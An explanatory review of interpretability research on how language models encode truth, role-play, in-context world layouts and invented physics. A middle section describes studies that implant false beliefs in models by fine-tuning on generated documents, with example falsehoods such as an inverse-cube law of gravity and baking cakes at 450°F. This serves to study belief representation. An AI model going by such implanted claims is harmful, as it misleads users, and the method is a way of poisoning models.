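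They also trained a probe to tell the persona's beliefs from false claims the persona would have rejected. The probe was 95 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This could mean that a model encodes what a character would accept separately from what is true, a kind of signal it would need to write fiction. However, one group of claims is largely abandoned scientific theories and the other includes invented historical events, so the probe may only have learned to recognise old theories.

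### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A role reversed Gemma's encoding of true and false answers, while a prompted role moved Llama's encoding of false claims only slightly, but the two teams measured different things.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the hidden state | At "Yes" or "No" in the model's answer | At the end of a statement in the user's message |
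| Claims | About the topic of the conversation, and sometimes about the model | About the world, on topics the role may never have mentioned |
| Probe training | Answers to generic questions, on ordinary and opposite days | Plain statements outside any conversation |
| Result | Whether false answers outrank true ones | How far false claims move towards true ones |

Where the text appears in the conversation probably does not explain the disagreement on its own. A role might affect the model's answers more than statements in the user's message, because the answers belong to the character the model is playing. But when Sturgeon and colleagues scored the statements as part of the model's own message instead, their results did not change significantly.

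The choice of claims probably matters more. One of the questions about consciousness is "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and the answer depends on who "you" is. If the model is playing a conscious being, "Yes" is the right answer for that character, so a reversal need not involve any change in how the model encodes facts about the world. A statement about the aether means the same thing whatever role the model plays. A change in who "you" is also can't explain every reversal, since a claim about what chakras do is about the world.

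The conversations also keep asserting the claims that the researchers then test, whereas a prompt that describes Darwin can leave out the aether. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this difference matters. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B, the model Sturgeon and colleagues used, that false claims were true, using the most convincing of 20 prompts for each of 24 claims. A truth probe then generally classed the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. So a prompt can reverse a truth reading in Llama too, if it argues for the claim itself. Assertion may even be the main factor, because the story about the sun also contained false claims but presented them as fiction, and it changed little.

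The results may also differ because the researchers trained their probes on different kinds of text. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on answers, so it may still partly track which answer suits the speaker, despite the opposite-day control. A probe trained only on plain statements is less likely to have learned this. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers could have Gemma play Darwin and argue for the aether over several turns, then apply both probes at both positions.

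None of the reversals shows that a model has lost the real facts. When Slocum and colleagues told the prompted Llama to answer from common sense and first principles, it often gave the real facts again, even though the probe had classed them as false.

### False facts that training implants

Training can implant a false claim more deeply than a prompt can. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat it as true. They fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from believable news events, through technical errors such as "Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane", to blatant falsehoods such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

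The model came to use the believable claims much as it uses real knowledge. It applied them in practical tasks and in rough estimates several steps removed from the claim, and it argued for them against another model that took the opposite side. Longer reasoning did not help it find the error. After training on documents that recommend baking cakes at 450°F, Qwen3-32B identified the usual 350°F as common advice in its reasoning but still answered 450°F.

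The false law of gravity was less stable. Newton's law makes gravity four times weaker at twice the distance, while an inverse-cube law would make it eight times weaker. The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and false beliefs about gravity affected even its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it identified the law as false. The request strongly hinted that the text contained an error, so the model only had to find the least plausible claim. To do that, it must still have had some information that conflicted with the law. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were generally the easiest to dislodge, and truth probes were least likely to classify them as true.

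This matters for the upward-falling glass because a model may be able to calculate with a law that it still represents in some way as wrong. To look for a sign of this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to find any direction that separates false claims from true ones, including on topics the probe had not seen. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most believable ones. One probe relied partly on a feature of the hidden states that responds to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may encode implanted falsehoods a little like hypotheticals. This is only a hint, because the probe also responded to how ordinary a text seems, and the training documents contained unusually many words that express surprise.

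Slocum and colleagues warned at the top of each document that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. The model still absorbed the believable claims, and only the blatant falsehoods became harder to implant. In another version, they trained the model on conversations in which the prompt contained the false account, a label calling it false and an instruction to pretend it was true. After this training, the model no longer treated any of the claims as true without the prompt. The researchers suggest that the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play but not its ordinary knowledge.

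A simpler explanation is that the prompt already contained everything the model needed to produce the answers, so training had little to add to its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) offer some support for this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact. At a low learning rate, the model came to treat a fact as true only when it appeared in the prompt, although nobody had told it to pretend. At higher learning rates, it began to treat the facts as true without the prompt too.

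They also looked for signs of disbelief by translating the model's middle-layer hidden states into words and counting terms such as "false" and "incorrect". Before training, Qwen produced far more of these terms when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. When Qwen did go along with a false fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. Before training, it therefore kept track of both the claim and its falsity. After training, the signs of disbelief had largely disappeared, but the model still tended to abandon blatant falsehoods when challenged, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound, so that thunder arrives before lightning.

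Sutradhar and Roger also found that training models to believe a single false fact made them worse at telling real things from invented ones. They tested this by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts (the school in the Harry Potter novels) and a made-up substance called orrenite. The model trained to take its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability.

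## Whether models can build and use a world defined only in the prompt

A false fact in a prompt is usually a single statement that a model can repeat when asked about it, but a model may have to infer things about an invented world that aren't in the prompt. Suppose a prompt describes a tower where objects fall upwards, and a wizard under its stone ceiling who lets go of a glass. If the description doesn't include where the shards end up, the model has to build a representation of the tower and use it to work out the answer. A model could build the representation but fail to use it.

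### A grid hidden in a list of words

The simplest experiments replace the tower with a grid of words. In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They never showed the grid to the model, Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contained only a random walk, which is a list of words produced by starting somewhere on the grid and repeatedly moving to a neighbouring place. The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word counted as correct.

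The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot had no clear pattern after a short walk, but after a long one, the words in the late layers formed a recognisable grid. The words' ordinary meanings can't explain the grid, because the researchers had assigned the words to positions at random. The pattern is therefore an in-context representation, like the encoding of energy that Song and colleagues looked for.

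To measure how well the hidden states match the grid, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, which has nothing to do with physical energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states.

For example, a square of four words might have "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "milk" and "sand" below them. If each hidden state had two numbers and the states matched the square exactly, apple would be at $(0, 1)$, bird at $(1, 1)$, milk at $(0, 0)$ and sand at $(1, 0)$. Each of the four neighbouring pairs would have a squared distance of 1, and the sum counts every pair twice, so $E$ would be 8. If the model swapped "bird" and "sand", two of the neighbouring pairs would lie along diagonals, with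 a squared distance of 2, and $E$ would be 12.

Low energy alone doesn't show that the hidden states contain information about the grid, because the energy would also be zero if all four words had the same hidden state. One remedy is to divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, including those that aren't neighbours. That sum is 16 for both arrangements, so the correct one scores 0.5, the lowest possible value for a square, and the faulty one scores 0.75. Park and colleagues instead rescaled the hidden states to a fixed spread, and their results stayed similar but became noisier.

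As the walk grew longer, the energy fell and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first organises the words and that this organisation then lets it predict well.

They also tested the days of the week, which models tend to encode as a ring in calendar order. The researchers shuffled the days into a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The calendar ring stayed in the two directions along which the model's representations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With enough pairs, the model's predictions followed the new order. Keeping the real order while also encoding an invented one is roughly what a model would need to do with the direction of falling in the wizard's tower.

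### A pattern that copying could produce

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), a reply to Park and colleagues, argues that the model may not use the grid at all. An *induction circuit* is a well-known copying mechanism made of two kinds of attention head, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. Induction heads then find earlier appearances of the current word and copy whatever came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" the next time it reads "apple". That prediction is always a valid next step in a random walk, and the model can make it without a map of the grid.

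In the reply's experiments, the model put about 90 per cent of its probability on valid neighbours after a walk of about a thousand words. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 40 per cent, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30 per cent. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85 per cent. The grid pattern remained without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads.

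The four-word square shows why previous-token heads could create the pattern by accident. Let $a$, $b$, $m$ and $s$ be the starting vectors for apple, bird, milk and sand, all perpendicular and of length 1. Every pair then has a squared distance of 2, so there is no trace of the square. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so on average apple becomes $a + \tfrac{1}{2}(b + m)$, and the other words change in the same way. The squared distances are now

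$$\lVert \text{apple} - \text{bird} \rVert^2 = \left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b + m - s) \right\rVert^2 = 1, \qquad \lVert \text{apple} - \text{sand} \rVert^2 = \lVert a - s \rVert^2 = 2$$

These are the squared lengths of a square's side and diagonal. The reply applies the same step to 16 random vectors and recovers a clear four-by-four grid. It does not explain why the pattern takes so long to appear when previous-token heads are active from the first words.

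Park and colleagues have some causal evidence for their view. They moved the current word's hidden state to another word's position along the two main directions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent after a random change. But copying could also produce this result. If the hidden state for "apple" comes to resemble the one for "sand", an induction circuit may look up the words that followed "sand". Predicting the next step is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses the grid. A better test would require an answer that never directly followed the current word in the walk.

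### The two-steps-down test

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked such a question in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. After the walk, their prompt listed pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. It then gave a new word, and the model had to supply its partner. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, after confirming that these models' hidden states generally came to reflect the grid.

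The models did badly. Their accuracy on the four-by-four grid reached about 40 per cent for both the one-step and the two-step rule, but guessing could score 33 per cent on either. For the one-step rule, a model could choose at random among the neighbours seen in the walk. For the two-step rule, it could use elimination, without any knowledge of the grid. A four-by-four grid has eight pairs of words two steps apart vertically, and no word belongs to more than one pair. Six pairs in the prompt use up 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a thirteenth, which leaves three to guess from.

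To test whether the models failed because they couldn't learn the rule from examples, Lepori and colleagues stated every word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models scored above 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failure. The wizard's tower is closer to this version, because its prompt states that objects fall upwards.

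When the words appeared again in the example pairs, their hidden states matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if the model encodes it there but doesn't use it. They tried longer walks, and prompts that began with solved examples from the same grid, but neither helped.

Even a change of format could keep the model from using the grid. The model reliably continued the walk with a valid word when the walk appeared in its own reply, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to continue it in a new message. Its hidden states encoded the grid at least as well in the second case. The copying explanation fits this result because an induction circuit looks up the current word, and at the start of a new message the preceding tokens are formatting, not a word from the grid.

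The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out their reasoning before they answer and so have a second way to build the grid. Some had partial success when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt stated the grid, and when asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. Hints about the grid's size and the kind of rule improved accuracy but didn't make it perfect.

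### Examples from other worlds

Newer models can do much better when the prompt includes solved examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues placed such examples before the two-step question, each with its own walk and pairs. The words were names of fruits, and each example assigned them to different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier example. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and even examples from grids of other shapes helped. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80 per cent with 32 examples and no written reasoning.

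The examples did not help the models encode the final grid more accurately, so better encoding does not explain their effect. Matsutani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their probe turned each word's hidden state into a point on a plane and predicted that two words were neighbours if their points were close. In layer 20 of the smallest model, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 without examples and 0.76 with 16 of them, where guessing gives 0.5. The Dirichlet energy also barely changed.

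The examples had moved the encoding. Each probe picks out a plane in the space of hidden states, and the researchers measured how far two planes overlap, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are identical. In the last layer, the planes for no examples and 16 examples overlapped by only 0.19. The planes for 16 and 32 examples overlapped by 0.88, so the encoding had nearly settled by 16 examples.

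An overlap of 0.19 probably exaggerates the change because it counts directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, as Ying and colleagues argued about truth probes. The change looks smaller when a probe trained on one kind of prompt is tested on the other. A probe trained on prompts without examples scored 0.66 on prompts with 16 examples, while a probe trained on prompts with 16 examples scored 0.74. The first probe still found part of the grid but missed much of it.

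### Removing the grid

To find out whether the models used the encoding, Matsutani and colleagues removed it from the words in the final walk:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i - \Pi\,(h_i - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state over all words, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the probe's plane. The subtraction moves every word to the same point in that plane and leaves the rest of its hidden state unchanged. In the four-word square, all the corners would move to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Since a model can hold other copies of the grid, the researchers trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the removal, 20 times in all.

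As a baseline for damage unrelated to the grid, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions, all perpendicular to the grid directions. They scaled this change so that it moved each word's hidden state as far as removing the grid directions did. The table shows the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer for the smallest Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid. A fall of 0.1 makes the answer about 10 per cent less likely.

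| Examples in the prompt | Grid directions removed | Random directions removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.221 | −0.104 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.054 |

Removing the grid did less damage than removing random directions without examples, but about twice as much with 16 examples. The damage from removing the grid, relative to removing random directions, rose with examples in all 15 combinations of three models and five grid shapes, and the increase was statistically significant in 12 of them.

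Most of this change comes from the baseline, since damage from the random removal fell in all 15 cases, while damage from removing the grid rose in only eight. Examples seem to make a model's answers more robust in general, and they protect least against removing the grid. This is reasonable evidence that the models rely on the grid more than before, but the effect is modest. The removal was also incomplete after 20 rounds, when a new probe in the last layer still scored 0.69, so the test may understate how much the models use the grid.

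A bigger problem for this interpretation is that the models may be answering partly by elimination. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about which words are neighbours, the Qwen3 models still did almost as well. Much of their improvement must therefore come from something other than the grid, such as learning from the examples that the answer is never a word already used in a pair. Shuffling made a clear difference to GPT-6.1-Terra and two other closed models, so they evidently use the order of the walk. But the researchers had no access to those models' hidden states, so the best evidence that models use the grid comes from models that nobody outside the companies can probe.

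### What a moved encoding means for probes

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "broken" on short news reports, and it fails on a long fantasy novel. The model might encode breakage separately in fiction, or the long prompt might have moved an encoding that news and fiction share, as the solved examples moved the grid. Training a second probe on the novel would show whether the information is there, but not why the first probe failed. The researcher could also put several pages of unrelated factual text before each news report and run the first probe again, and if it fails there too, fiction isn't the cause.

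Ablation is similarly limited, because a conclusion drawn from one prompt may not hold for another that contains exactly the same walk. Removing the grid from a prompt without examples did little specific damage, so someone who ran only that test would have concluded that the model doesn't use the grid.

### Descriptions of objects and movements

A grid of fruit involves no physics, because nothing in it has weight, falls or breaks. Some experiments come a little closer to physics by describing objects in space. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters descriptions such as "The cup is above the table." Probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising when the text contains the word "above".

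The researchers added the average hidden states for "above" and "right" and compared the direction of the sum with the direction for "diagonally above and right". The two were about 7 degrees apart when the researchers kept only the few directions that best captured the spatial relations, but about 67 degrees apart in the full hidden states. The close match therefore covers only a small part of what the model encodes.

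Tehenan and colleagues then steered the model towards each relation and asked it to name the object's direction. It gave the intended answer in 74 per cent of cases. The rate was 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5 per cent for "behind". They applied the steering just before the answer, so it may have made the word "above" more likely without changing where the model represented the cup. A better test would be to ask what the cup would land on if it fell, because the steering doesn't directly promote the answer, "the table".

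*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on descriptions that require several steps. In one task, the prompt gave a starting point and a series of moves, and the model had to choose the final position. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was correct 62 per cent of the time in English. Probes for the position worked best in the middle layers, with an $R^2$ of about 0.4, and much worse near the output. Patching in middle-layer hidden states from a different series of moves shifted the model's answers towards that series' end point. Patching the last layers had little effect.

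The model therefore used the positions it had encoded, at least in part. An and colleagues' prompt included every move, and Lepori and colleagues' control included every coordinate. In both cases, the models did better than when they had to infer a layout from a walk. Some of the success reflects arithmetic, since adding up coordinates gives the final position.

The encodings also seem to depend on the task. An and colleagues split the hidden states into separate features and compared the ones that mattered for following moves, tracking which way someone is facing, and working out where objects lie relative to each other. The tasks shared only 12 to 18 per cent of these features. A probe for the position of a falling glass might therefore need retraining when a story switches from describing the glass's path to describing what it is next to.

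## How models fill in the physics that a story leaves unstated

A story can leave most of its physics unstated, whereas a prompt about a grid of shuffled words must supply the whole layout because the grid has no connection with the real world. A novelist who writes that a wizard's glass slipped from his hand onto the stone floor rarely adds that glass is brittle or that gravity acts in the tower. Readers supply both facts from their knowledge of the real world, and a model that continues the novel sensibly must do something equivalent. It might draw on the encoding of brittleness that it uses for news reports, or on patterns it has learned from other novels.

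### When an unstated fact is true in a story

Readers seem to assume that a story's world works like ours unless the author indicates otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, turned this into a precise rule using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. An author tells a story $f$ as fiction, but in some possible worlds a narrator tells the same story as known fact. Let $W_f^{\phi}$ be the worlds of this kind in which a claim $\phi$ is true, $W_f^{\neg\phi}$ the ones in which it is false, and $d(w)$ the amount by which a world $w$ differs from ours. Then $\phi$ is true in the story if

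$$\text{some } w \in W_f^{\phi} \text{ has } d(w) < d(w') \text{ for every } w' \in W_f^{\neg\phi}$$

Suppose the author mentions that the glass fell and then turns to the wizard's conversation. The text fits worlds in which the glass shattered, and also worlds in which a hidden spell saved it or the stone was as soft as wool. But the spell or the soft stone would be an extra difference from our world, so the glass breaks in the closest worlds, and it is therefore true in the novel that it broke. If the glass landed on a thick rug instead, worlds where it broke and worlds where it didn't might be equally close to ours, and the rule would make neither outcome true in the novel.

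Lewis offered a second version, which measures distance from the world as the author's community believed it to be. The philosopher Stacie Friend, in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, discusses a case where the two versions give different results. In a society that believes the earth is flat, someone tells a story that ends with a ship sailing beyond the horizon. The ship sails on safely under the first version, but the original audience would have concluded that it did not.

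The rules give the same result for the wizard's glass, because people who use glass know that it breaks. They would give different results for a medieval tale in which the wizard drops a heavy ball and a light one from his tower, if the audience accepted Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. Language models learn from texts by people who held such beliefs and by people who rejected them, so a model could fill in the physics either way.

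In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan calls this the *principle of minimal departure*. Readers assume that a story's world matches the real one except where the text requires a difference. When Gregor Samsa turns into an insect in Kafka's "The Metamorphosis", they give him six legs and the ability to climb walls, but they don't conclude that insects can talk. Readers also take some defaults from genre, such as expecting a dragon to breathe fire because dragons in other stories do.

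Friend sees a problem with asking which world is closest. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, mice built the earth as a supercomputer. If they had, much else might be different too, and it's hard to say whether people would still think and feel as they do. She proposes that readers start with every real fact and remove only those that the work excludes. The same approach works for the wizard's tower. A spell that lights candles gives no reason to drop gravity, so nobody has to work out what physics would be like if magic existed. A model that worked this way could use one encoding of physics and make local exceptions to it.

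Critics object that Friend's view fills stories with clutter. It implies, for example, that in Voltaire's *Candide* the Higgs boson gives particles their mass. Friend accepts this, but adds that readers need to imagine such a fact only if the question comes up. Similarly, a model may not need to encode the glass's brittleness while the glass stands safely on a shelf. If a probe found no sign of brittleness then, that would be weak evidence against carry-over. Researchers should instead probe the model at the point in the story where the glass falls.

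### What people carry over into fiction

Weisberg and Goodstein tested the assumption in 2009, in an experiment that Friend describes. Participants read three short stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic, and judged whether real-world facts that the stories didn't mention were true in the stories' worlds. In the realistic story, they accepted about three quarters of the mathematical facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and about three quarters of the scientific facts, such as that people have hearts. In the other stories, they accepted mathematical facts at the same rate but only about half of the scientific facts. Even in the least realistic story, they accepted over a quarter of the social conventions, such as that it is rude to pick one's nose.

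These figures probably understate how much people carry over from the real world into a story. Nothing in a realistic story could make 2 + 2 = 4 false, so the participants who rejected it may have been judging whether it was relevant to the story's subject.

Friend cites a 1992 experiment by Gernsbacher and two colleagues that tested whether readers infer a character's unstated emotions as they read or only when someone asks. In one story, Tom steals money from the shop where his friend works, and the friend loses his job. Participants then read a printed word aloud as fast as they could, which didn't require thinking about the story. They were slower when the word didn't match the emotion the story implied, so they had already inferred Tom's guilt while reading. An equivalent test for a model would record the hidden state just after the wizard's glass lands, before the text mentions any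 damage, and apply a probe for "broken".

Facts should mostly carry over in one direction, from reality into fiction. Salomon-Amend and Rips, in *How Do We Regard Fictional People?*, found that people were willing to say that Queen Victoria could exist in the world of Jane Eyre, though the novel never mentions her, but were less willing to say that Jane Eyre could exist in Queen Victoria's world. A model needs the same asymmetry to use real physics in a story without letting the story's events affect its factual answers.

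### Why conjuring a frog is harder than lifting one

Real physics affects people's judgements even about magic that violates it. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics*, asked 195 American adults to rank ten spells cast on a frog by how much effort each would take a wizard. Spells that violated more basic physical principles were generally ranked as taking more effort.

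| What the spell changes | Spells | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the frog exists | Conjure it, make it cease to exist | Highest |
| Its kind or number | Turn it into a mouse, split it in two | High |
| Its size, material or visibility | Double its size, turn it to stone, make it invisible | Middle |
| Its position or colour | Teleport it one foot, levitate it one foot, turn it purple | Lowest |

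Very early in life, infants expect objects to continue existing, and a bit later they expect objects not to change kind. The frog can change position and colour without becoming a different thing. Just over half of the participants ranked conjuring as the hardest spell.

In a second study, 340 people decided how many magic points each spell should take, with the colour change fixed at ten. One group rated the original spells, while the other rated larger versions, such as conjuring a cow or levitating a frog 100 feet. The larger version took more points in every case, although no participant saw both. In each group, conjuring took about four times as many points as levitating. A third study with 479 people gave the same results, and the researchers had registered its methods and analysis in advance.

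When magic breaks one physical principle in a story, people apparently keep using the rest of their physical knowledge. Shtulman and Morgan (2017) studied this intuition in undergraduates and preschool children in *The explanatory structure of unexplainable events*. In their example, levitating a stone seems "more impossible" than levitating a feather, even though size ought not to matter once magic has suspended the laws of physics.

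People might instead have learned from novels and games which spells take more effort. McCoy and Ullman doubt this, because participants with more and less exposure to fantasy ranked the spells almost identically (a correlation of at least 0.96 in the first study). But the participants were all American adults, and even the less exposed half had probably seen plenty of magic on screen.

The problem is worse for a language model, whose training text typically includes fantasy novels and the rule books of games that rate how hard spells are to cast. If a model ranked the ten spells as people do, it could be repeating those sources. It would be harder for a model to copy ratings for spells that no novelist or game designer is likely to have rated, such as making a cello forget its lowest string, but it is also less clear what physics implies about them.

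### Plot holes

A plot hole often appears where the author of a story has lost track of a fact that readers carry over. In the film *The Dark Knight Rises*, police officers spend months trapped underground and come out clean-shaven. The film doesn't have to mention that beards grow for this to be a mistake. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, build such knowledge into their definition of a continuity error. In simplified notation, a statement $\phi$ is an error if

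$$F \cup B_F \models \neg\phi$$

where $F$ is everything else in the story, $B_F$ is the set of readers' real-world beliefs that carry over to it by Lewis's rule, and $\models$ means that the left side implies the right.

To test whether models notice such errors, the researchers took a fact from the first act of a short story and had a language model rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. Human readers checked the results and kept 207 flawed stories, and the researchers added 207 unaltered ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 76 per cent of the stories correctly, the same as a group of English students. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model scored 61 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current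 models would do.

Models miscounted the characters who were still alive, and sometimes they flagged the magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. The second mistake suggests that they applied too much real-world knowledge to the story, since a model that simply imitated other fairy tales would be expected to accept the magic. But the models were prompted to look for errors, which may have made them more likely to flag anything odd.

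Ahuja and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for errors in stories that models wrote, with a second check on each error it found. It flagged 31 per cent of a set of original fairy tales and at least 45 per cent of the models' summaries of them. It also flagged 14 per cent of a set of classic tales and between 27 and 53 per cent of the modern retellings, depending on the model that wrote them.

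One summary left out the part where a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, so he goes straight from sleeping to chasing a prince. Ahuja and colleagues count this as a contradiction, though a reader who follows minimal departure could infer that something woke him. In a retelling with a modern setting, a horse talks to its owner and nobody reacts. The model kept a fairy-tale convention in a setting where readers expect ordinary horses.

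Comparing the results with those for the original stories accounts for some false alarms, but perhaps not enough. A detector that wrongly flags magic as an error may do so more often when the magic happens in a modern city. Few of these errors concern physics. Every flaw in the benchmark's stories starts from a fact stated in the first act, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can remember the text and reason about it. It tests unstated physical knowledge only where the contradiction depends on that knowledge.

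### Stories with little for physics to do

Another drawback of counting physical mistakes in generated stories is that the stories may contain few physical events. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) had four models each write 1,000 stories in English and 1,000 in German. Every story started from the first sentence of a published work, most of them novels from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A classifier labelled each sentence by how it presents space. "Action space" is where characters move and use objects, while "perceived space" is what they sense and sets a mood. The classifier matched human labels for 78 per cent of a sample of generated sentences.

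In the first 15 sentences, about 19 per cent of human sentences were classed as perceived space, compared with about 47 per cent of GPT-4.1's sentences in English and 38 per cent in German. Across whole stories in English, all four models wrote more perceived space than human authors, and three of them wrote less action space. The German results were less uniform, and only GPT-4.1 stayed above the human level of perceived space throughout.

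An ordinary scene can depend on a lot of unstated physics. In Frank Norris's novel *McTeague*, McTeague leaves a pitcher at a saloon on his way to dinner and picks it up, full of beer, on his way back. This makes sense only because pitchers hold liquid and stay where people leave them. GPT-4.1's version starts with the same sentence, but then McTeague sits under a yellow light and turns a fork over in his hands while rain threatens outside. That scene gives the model few chances to get the physics wrong.

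The classifier doesn't measure whether the physics in a story is right, and Rohrbacher and colleagues don't claim that it does. But their results mean that finding few physical mistakes is weak evidence unless one also counts the events in which a mistake was possible. A better test would give the model a scene that depends on physics. For example, a wizard could leave a full glass of water on his windowsill, spend the day at a market and come home thirsty. The model would have to keep track of where the glass is and whether it still holds water. In another version, a crow could knock the glass off the sill at noon.

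### Carry-over or imitation

Even if a model's stories passed every test of this kind, the results would not show whether it represents fictional and real physics in the same way. A single encoding of brittleness would lead to broken glasses in both news reports and fantasy. But human authors also follow minimal departure, so the fantasy novels in the training data contain many glasses that break when they fall. A model could learn how glass behaves in fantasy from those novels alone, encode this separately from what it learned from factual texts, and still write the same stories.

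Facts that seldom come up in fantasy are more informative. Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, so an egg takes longer to boil on a mountain. If a model writes a story in which a wizard has to boil his egg for longer on a mountain peak, the model has probably used something it learned from factual texts.

Implanted facts would give firmer evidence. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to treat 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes, though most cakes would burn at that heat. Researchers could ask this model, and the same model before that training, for stories in which a witch bakes a cake. If the witch set her oven to 450°F only in the trained model's stories, existing fiction could not explain the difference.

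Even so, the result would establish only that factual training affects the model's fiction. The model might recall the temperature in the form it uses for recipes and convert it into a separate encoding for the story. The witch's cake would burn with or without this conversion, so the result would not show whether recipes and stories share an encoding.

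## How models reason under invented physical laws

Most stories follow real physics, so a model can often describe a falling glass correctly by imitating other stories. Imitation helps much less in an *altered-law world*, an invented world whose physical laws differ from ours. The prompt may state these laws or leave the model to work them out. Few texts describe such a world, and memorised answers about real objects are often wrong there. A wrong answer can also show which law the model used instead.

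### One push under two laws

In real physics, force equals mass times acceleration, $F = ma$. Suppose that in an invented world force equals mass times velocity, $F = mv$. A force of 6 units pushes a mass of 2 units, starting from rest, for 4 seconds. Under the real law the acceleration is $6/2 = 3$, so the speed grows by 3 every second:

$$v = \frac{F}{m}\,t = 3 \times 4 = 12$$

The object then keeps moving at 12 after the push ends. Under the invented law,

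$$v = \frac{F}{m} = 3$$

from the moment the push begins, and the speed drops to zero when it ends.

| Question | $F = ma$ | $F = mv$ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 4 seconds of pushing | 12 | 3 |
| Speed after 8 seconds of pushing | 24 | 3 |
| Speed after 4 seconds with twice the force | 24 | 6 |
| Speed just after a 4-second push ends | 12 | 0 |

If a model in the $F = mv$ world answers 12 to the first question, it has probably applied real physics. A subtler error is to give the correct speed of 3 during the push but then let the object coast after the push ends, which uses the new formula but still assumes real inertia.

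A single answer is rarely conclusive. A model could get 12 by using real physics or by multiplying 6 by 2 instead of dividing. Changing the push to 8 seconds would distinguish these errors, because real physics would then give 24 while the multiplication would still give 12. Some questions can't reveal whether a model is using real physics. Doubling the force doubles the speed under both laws, so a model asked only how the speed changes could answer correctly by using $F = ma$ throughout.

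### Three invented worlds

$F = mv$ governs the easiest of the three worlds in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026). Without being told the law, models read 12 everyday observations, such as a block that moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it, and had to find rules that explained them all.

The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is up. In the hardest world, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1 per cent of its value per second, such as the swing of a spring, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit.

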